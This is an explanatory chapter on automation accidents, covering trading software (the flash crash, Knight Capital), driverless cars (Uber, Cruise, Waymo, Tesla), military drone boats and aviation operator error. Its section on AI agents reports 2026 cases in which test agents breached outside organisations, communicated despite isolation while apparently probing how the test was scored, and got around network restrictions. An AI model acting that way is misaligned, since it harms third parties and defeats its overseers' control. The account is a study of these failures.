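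## Trading software: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but exchanges can stop trading much sooner. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted a collapsing market for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital had no comparable safeguard on its own software, and a 45-minute error cost it more than $460 million.

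### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. Their staffs jointly explained the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited version of the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

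Share prices had been falling since the morning on bad news about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

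A volume rule makes some sense because a busy market can usually absorb larger orders, but volume can also rise when no new investor wants to buy. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long, bought many of the first E-mini contracts and then began to sell them. With few other buyers left, they traded with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy the E-mini fell to about 58 million dollars, and the price dropped more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

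At 2:45:28 the CME's "stop logic", which detects when a cascade of orders is about to push the price too far, paused trading for five seconds. The price then stabilised and soon began to rise.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying E-minis and selling shares. As share prices fell, many trading firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could check the data for errors. Each pause was prudent, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Some sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", token prices that market makers posted only because they had to quote something. Accenture's shares fell from about 40 dollars to one cent and recovered within four minutes, according to a passage quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

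Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. level. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The other trades stood, so an investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the 2:40 p.m. level got no relief.

### The dispute over the cause

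Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. In a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were about 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the price had risen during part of its sale. The first point is weak because the program sold into a few minutes of very thin trading rather than evenly over the day. The second is stronger because, by the regulators' figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and roughly 40,000 after it, while prices were recovering. Its selling could therefore have caused the crash only if buyers were also scarce, as the regulators' staffs argued.

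*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) compared trading in the E-mini on 6 May with trading on the three previous days. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This does not show that their behaviour was harmless, since a habit of quickly selling unwanted contracts may do harm only when nobody else is buying.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, blamed a breakdown of arbitrage between markets, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one market. An article in INSEAD Knowledge about their work reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. It is consistent with the official account and adds a reason for the shortage of buyers.

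Nearly five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to it. This was the first time they had alleged that manipulation played a part (Fortune, 2015). The CFTC's complaint (2015) described a program that typically placed four to six very large sell orders at successive prices. Sarao allegedly never meant to complete these sales. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think many people want to sell, which can push the price down.

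Sarao settled the civil case. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced more than $38 million in penalties and his admission that he had contributed to an extreme order imbalance that day. That admission is poor evidence of what caused the crash, because he had faced criminal charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He received a year of home detention after four months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

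The CFTC's own complaint weakens the case that Sarao caused the crash. It lists 4 and 5 May among the days on which he manipulated prices, but the market did not collapse on either. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market and found that order imbalances as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They could not rule out that other firms' programs reacted to his orders, but they thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. The large sale in a thin market remains the best-supported explanation.

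They also questioned whether the pause ended the crash. CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, and the regulators' staffs broadly agreed. But reports of share trades had been arriving later and later as prices fell. Around the time of the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the late trades began to be labeled as late. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. This idea is preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the recovery either way.

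### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, the software that sent orders to exchanges, split each customer order into smaller ones. Until 2003 it used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders until someone stopped it.

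In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician mistakenly copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the error.

The programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Before the market opened, Knight also received 212 customer orders that would activate Power Peg, at first only on the eighth server. In 45 minutes, the old code generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each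 order.

Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They unknowingly made the fault worse, much as the pilots of Lion Air 610 did when they retracted the flaps and allowed MCAS to operate again.

Senior staff had seen a large position building at the opening. The account that held it had a 2 million dollar limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop an order. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares and sold short another 3.15 billion.

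Knight had recently received a similar warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used data left over from a weekend test to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. NORAD had made much the same error after its 1979 false alarm, when it concentrated on keeping test data out of its warning computers.

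The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars and required it to hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3 per cent of Knight's loss, and the loss gave other firms a far greater incentive to check their software than the fine did.

### The safeguards

Regulators and exchanges introduced new safeguards in stages.

| In force from | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Single-stock circuit breakers | Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes |
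| December 2010 | Ban on stub quotes | Market makers must quote prices reasonably close to the market |
| July 2011 | Pre-trade risk controls | Brokers must block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits |
| April 2013 | Price bands for single stocks, replacing the 2010 breakers | Shares cannot trade too far from their average price over the previous five minutes; the usual limit for large companies is 5 per cent |
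| April 2013 | Revised market-wide circuit breakers | All trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent; at 20 per cent it stops until the next day |
| November 2015 | System-testing rules | Exchanges and other central systems must test their software, plan for failures and report them to the SEC |

All exchanges had to pause trading in a share at the same time. Otherwise orders could move from an exchange that had slowed trading to one that had not, as happened on 6 May. The 2010 circuit breakers reacted only after a bad trade, and one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. Price bands block the bad trade, and trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

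Market-wide circuit breakers existed in 2010, but their thresholds were too high for the flash crash to trigger them. The revised threshold of 7 per cent would have stopped trading before the market reached its low, 9 to 10 per cent down.

The rule on pre-trade controls was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The 2015 testing rules would not have covered Knight's router, because they generally apply to exchanges rather than brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

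### How the safeguards performed

In 2012, *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* warned that a different trigger could still cause another flash crash despite the reforms. On 24 August 2015, US shares plunged at the opening after Chinese shares fell sharply. The price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned, partly because traders could not value a fund while some of those shares were not trading. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but so many separate pauses also made it harder to find the right price. The exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen.

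The market-wide breakers had their main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent. Trading resumed without the chaos of 2010, but prices did not always recover. On 16 March the index closed 12 per cent down. A 15-minute pause can bring back buyers who left in confusion, but it does not remove the reasons other investors have to sell.

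On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth 58 million dollars but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order worth 444 billion. According to Britain's financial regulators, the bank's controls blocked 255 billion dollars of it, and the rest went to a trading program. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The program sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and the main Stockholm index briefly fell about 8 per cent. Citigroup's controls worked much better than Knight's, but the warnings, like Knight's 97 emails, depended on someone reading them. The regulators fined Citigroup nearly 62 million pounds in 2024.

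In June 2024 the system that publishes the price bands failed after a software update, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which had been trading above 600,000 dollars, appeared to fall to 185 dollars. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the low-priced trades. It refused to cancel others made at more than 700,000 dollars when trading resumed, which cost the broker Interactive Brokers about 48 million dollars. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of accident, in which a safeguard gives the system a new way to fail.

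New US tariffs severely tested the market's safeguards again in April 2025. The S&P 500 fell almost 5 per cent on 3 April and 6 per cent the next day, but neither fall was large enough to trigger the market-wide breakers. On 7 April a false report that the tariffs would be suspended helped lift the index more than 8 per cent from its low before it fell again. The market-wide breakers could not have stopped that surge, because they respond only to falls.

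### Why markets could correct faster, and where that advantage ends

The SEC approved the first single-stock circuit breakers on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash and almost four months before SEC and CFTC staff published their explanation of it. The SEC could act so quickly because a pause limits the damage whatever the cause, and a five-minute pause does little harm. Grounding the 737 MAX after its first crash would also have limited the damage, but it would have cost airlines and Boeing far more, and an air-defence battery that stops firing may let a real missile through.

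Exchanges can also undo some of the harm by cancelling trades. They cancelled the worst trades of 6 May within hours, whereas nothing could reverse the shootdown of Flight 655. But cancellation can hurt a firm that bought a share at a very low price and then sold it, because the firm is left owing a share if the exchange cancels only the purchase. Trading firms told the regulators' staffs that this risk was one of the things they considered on 6 May when deciding whether to keep trading. Partly for this reason, the rules written after the crash allow exchanges to cancel only clearly mistaken trades. In Knight's case the exchanges cancelled trades in just six stocks, so most of the loss stood.

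Experts still disagree about the flash crash, although investigators of market accidents have unusually good data, with orders and trades recorded to the millisecond. The records show what each program did, but the programs are usually secret, and no record shows whether a trader meant to complete an order. Aldrich and colleagues add that nobody can rerun the day with one participant removed. Engineers, by contrast, can put a faulty sensor reading into a flight simulator.

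The advantage also depends on someone having the power to stop every market at once. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, their software closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions (bets made with borrowed money) in about a day, and the forced sales pushed prices down further.

### The four questions

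Nobody caught either problem before the software was in use. Waddell & Reed's program worked as intended, and no rule required anyone to test what it would do in a thin market. Knight's error would have been much easier to catch. The SEC concluded that a simple check of the installation could have prevented it.

During the flash crash, an automatic trading pause probably halted the fall in the E-mini, but too late to protect individual shares. At Knight, people saw the problem almost immediately but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

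Investigators fully explained the Knight failure. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes modern markets as complex and tightly coupled. The flash crash fits that description well, so it may not have had a single cause.

The corrections have made mistaken prices less extreme and shorter-lived but have not stopped software from sending mistaken orders. Citigroup's failure came almost ten years after Knight's, when Citigroup's regulators required pre-trade controls and testing of trading programs.

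## Accidents with driverless cars, AI agents and autonomous weapons

Knight Capital's engineers could, in principle, have read the old code that nearly ruined the firm. Driverless cars and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) rely partly on software trained on data. Nobody can read such software to find out in advance how it will handle an unfamiliar situation, so many faults appear only in use. Who notices these faults, and how soon others hear about them, then matters a great deal.

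### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

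| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other"; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, now directly ahead; the system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
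| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The unstable labels look like a failure of learned recognition, but the other faults followed from rules that engineers had written.

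One of those rules delayed emergency braking for one second so that the system could check the danger or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the report's figures, the car then had about 22 metres left and needed about 21 metres to stop with the braking power that Tempe police calculated. Full braking at that moment would have stopped the car just in time or made the impact much slower.

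The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, so the real odds of avoiding a collision were probably somewhat worse.

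The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut the number to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

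The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. One could reasonably reverse that order, because Uber knew some operators used their phones but still made one person's attention the only protection against a system it expected to fail.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It put two people in each car, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on. Engineers had solved the radar conflict by changing the frequency of Uber's radars, which suggests they could have kept the braking on from the start.

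### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her, according to Fortune (2024).

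Cruise briefed officials the next day, including staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed these meetings for the company. According to Cruise's summary of the review, its staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Some employees knew about it but had not told the colleagues giving the briefings, who found out while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

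California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to software engineer Luu's condensed version of the review, the department maintained that the video it saw had left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a report to NHTSA 30 days after the crash. The firm's conclusion covered only the oral briefings, however, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

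### What companies must report

An order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 required Cruise to report the crash. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises constantly, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

A company must report a crash within five days if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs a tow, and companies report most lesser crashes monthly. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

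Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes; they now have longer. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up on reports, and that companies usually contacted it at once about the worst cases. The longer deadline therefore probably does little harm. It matters more that the order covers only crashes, and that companies may ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential.

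### Waymo

The order does not require a report when a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because there has been no crash. As a result, regulators did not take notice until taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, had repeatedly passed buses that were picking up or dropping off children.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six reports by Atlanta's public schools since May 2025 of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The local television station WXIA-TV broadcast one of the cases in September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, which NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says was a response to a media report. Austin's school district documented 19 more cases, including one in which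 a student was still in the road.

Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on, according to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. According to the documents, the fault began with a software release of 20 August 2025. If the first Atlanta case happened in May, either the August date is wrong or the case had another cause.

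Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November and filed a recall in December. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five school bus violations in Austin after the company said it had fixed the problem. A year later NHTSA opened a second inquiry because most of the known incidents had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

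Waymo acted much faster on floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day and began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A company that owns all its cars can update them without waiting for customers.

Waymo responded quickly after some of its taxis drove into closed construction zones, but the problem recurred. The company took its taxis off freeways in the spring of 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents. The taxis later returned to freeways, and in November California barred them from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,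 manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and filed another recall before it had finished a remedy.

### Tesla

Most Teslas on the road have only driver assistance, sold as Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD). In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records. A month earlier, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in New Jersey that killed a school board member. In these records, "engaged" can mean that the system was on within the previous 30 seconds or that the driver tried to turn it on. Being engaged does not show that the system caused the crash, and redactions make the cause hard for outsiders to check.

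NHTSA has learned more from its own investigation of how Tesla's FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust. It opened the investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian, and upgraded it in March 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes in which the software failed to detect in time that its cameras' view was impaired. The update Tesla made after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of them. NHTSA also thinks that limits in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report crashes.

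Tesla also runs driverless taxis in Austin. They had 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries, between the launch in June 2025 and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car, recorded in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA does not approve cars in advance, because manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards.

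Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Four involved driverless taxis moving at less than 5 mph. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of them at 53 mph, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four crashes. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition accusing Tesla's taxis of speeding near schools, which so far is only an allegation.

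### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to their work. In the largest known case, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

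OpenAI let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, review the case, and METR published its findings on 26 August. It counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. These figures suggest that METR had extensive access to the agents' records, but it lacks the legal power to demand evidence that the NTSB has after a plane crash.

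On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had disclosed the incident and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

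All these cases fit the definition of an automation accident, since nobody at the companies intended the agents to enter the systems they did. The July attack and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed happened during tests. Tests are meant to reveal faults before use, but these were dangerous because the barrier around them failed, much as NORAD's test data reached its live screens in 1979.

### Autonomous weapons and AI-supported targeting

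The clearest military cases since 2022 come from US Navy trials of uncrewed boats. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month, and another had run into it and over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person familiar with both events blamed software failures and human error. In November The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril had stopped responding to commands during a test in May 2025. Anduril said such failures are a normal part of development.

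These accounts come from press reports based largely on videos, internal documents and unnamed sources. The Navy does not appear to have published an investigation of any of the three events. The events do not by themselves show poor oversight, because a trial is the right place for a boat to fail, provided that nobody is in its path.

Claims about AI-supported targeting are harder to assess. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, although a check had found the system wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

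Even if the officers were right, this would not establish an automation accident without evidence that a wrong output led to a particular strike. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, the resulting deaths followed from a policy, which may be worse than an accident but calls for a different remedy.

At least one widely reported accident never happened. In 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton seemed to describe a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator. He soon explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

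### How long disclosure took

The table shows the time from each event to its public disclosure.

| Event | When it happened | Who made it public, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber death, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | Police and Uber, at once | A day at most |
| Cruise dragging | 2 October 2023 | California's regulator, 24 October | 22 days |
| Waymo and school buses | From May 2025 | WXIA-TV, September 2025 | About four months |
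| Waymo and the flooded road | 20 April 2026 | NHTSA, 6 May | 16 days |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July | Three to five days |
| Anthropic models' breaches | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months |
| OpenAI agent and outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI, by 25 September | Five days at most |
| Navy boats that stopped responding | May 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, November 2025 | About six months |
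| Navy boat collision | July 2025 | Reuters, August 2025 | About a month |

Accidents were disclosed fastest when someone outside the company could see the harm. Police came to the crash in Tempe, and Hugging Face noticed intruders in its own systems. The dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco and the stalled boats were easier to keep quiet because the organisation that had failed held the best evidence.

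The table leaves out every accident that is still secret, so it misses the longest delays. This affects the military record most. A school district can complain about a driverless taxi, but people under fire seldom know whether software chose the target, and the strike may destroy the evidence. An enemy's claim that a weapon malfunctioned is hard to trust, and the force that fired it may classify the data. No public rule like NHTSA's order requires armed forces to report accidents with autonomous weapons within days. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can home in on a target without a pilot's control, yet hardly any official accident findings about them are public. With so many drones in use, it is much more likely that errors went unreported than that none occurred.

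### The four questions

Nobody fixed the faults in the civilian systems before they were used, though Uber's operators had often encountered jaywalkers, whom its software did not account for. The Navy found its boats' faults in trials, which is the best result in this group, provided it fixed them before putting the boats into service.

During these accidents, people and safeguards mostly failed. Uber's operator looked up a second before the impact, and Cruise's taxi had nobody inside to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, but it did stop the September training run.

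The NTSB explained the Tempe crash thoroughly, and none of the other cases has yet had a finished independent investigation of that quality. Cruise chose and paid its own investigators. OpenAI's outside reviewers published useful detail but depended on the company's cooperation. For the Navy's boats, the public has only press accounts of the cause.

Uber's repairs were specific and sensible, but it did too little testing afterwards to show much about whether they worked. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a recall meant to stop this. Unlike a programmer who deletes a faulty line of code, a company that retrains or adjusts learned software has to watch the cars on the road to find out whether the fault is gone.

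## Whether operators more often caught or caused the errors

The NTSB named the Uber operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and many other investigations have blamed the person at the controls. By a common estimate, human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. In 2016, when Uber was planning an air-taxi service, it called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to make the aircraft fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

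The estimate cannot support that conclusion, because it covers only flights that ended in accidents. If a crew deals with a failed instrument and lands normally, the flight never enters the accident statistics. The human share can also rise while pilots are improving, if engines become more reliable and cause fewer accidents. Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff* (2008) reported that airline mishaps involving pilot error fell from 14.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–1987 to 8.5 in 1998–2002.

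### The flights that did not crash

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), a NASA team, wrote in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that the industry collects large amounts of data on failures but rarely studies what people do on the flights that go well. They compared this lack of data on successes with the lack of data on lost bombers that the statistician Abraham Wald had to account for in the Second World War. Planners wanted to armour bombers where the returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, but Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back.

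Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, used what he called a thought experiment to show how large the gap might be. Jets made about 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the other flights, they did so about 48.8 million times.

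In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, NASA researchers wrote that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. The figure supports ALPA's campaign against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots.

The figure of 20 per cent does not show how often crews prevented accidents. It comes from a 2013 report by a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, which had data from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights. On a fifth of these flights, the observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat", meaning something the crew had to deal with. They did not judge how many of these malfunctions would have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing, and most probably would not have.

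The comparison is also lopsided because it counts crews' successes on all flights but their errors only on flights that had accidents. Pilots make mistakes on normal flights too. In the same observers' data, crews whose approach to the runway was unstable (too fast or too high, for example) abandoned the landing only 3 per cent of the time. The rest landed safely, so Holbrook's calculation counts none of these approaches as errors.

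Despite these objections, pilots of today's airliners very probably prevent more accidents than they cause. Crews prevented more accidents than they contributed to if, without them, more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,880 accidents and contributed to 310. Nobody knows the real share, but it is very likely above one in 157,000, since designers of these aircraft rely on pilots to handle failures. This does not answer Uber's argument, because Uber wanted a new kind of aircraft that could handle failures without a pilot.

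### The hardest tasks with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for expecting trouble from operators. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people whatever they could not automate, which tends to be the rare and confusing situations. They also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not practise, and they are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

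The FAA's working group reviewed 26 accidents involving autopilots and related systems, and much of what it found fits this argument. Pilots made manual flying errors in more than 60 per cent of the accidents. In over half, they had lost track of what the aircraft was doing and were not ready to take control, and in about a quarter they were overconfident in the automation. The group chose these accidents because they involved such systems, so the percentages do not apply to accidents in general. Malfunctions played a part in only 15 per cent of the 26 accidents but in more than half of 20 serious incidents that crews kept from becoming accidents. Crews seem to have coped better with broken equipment than with working automation that they misunderstood.

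On 1 June 2009, ice caused the speed readings on Air France flight 447, an Airbus, to disagree over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, although an automated voice was calling out "stall". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes the crash to both human error and poor design, since many other alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand what was happening.

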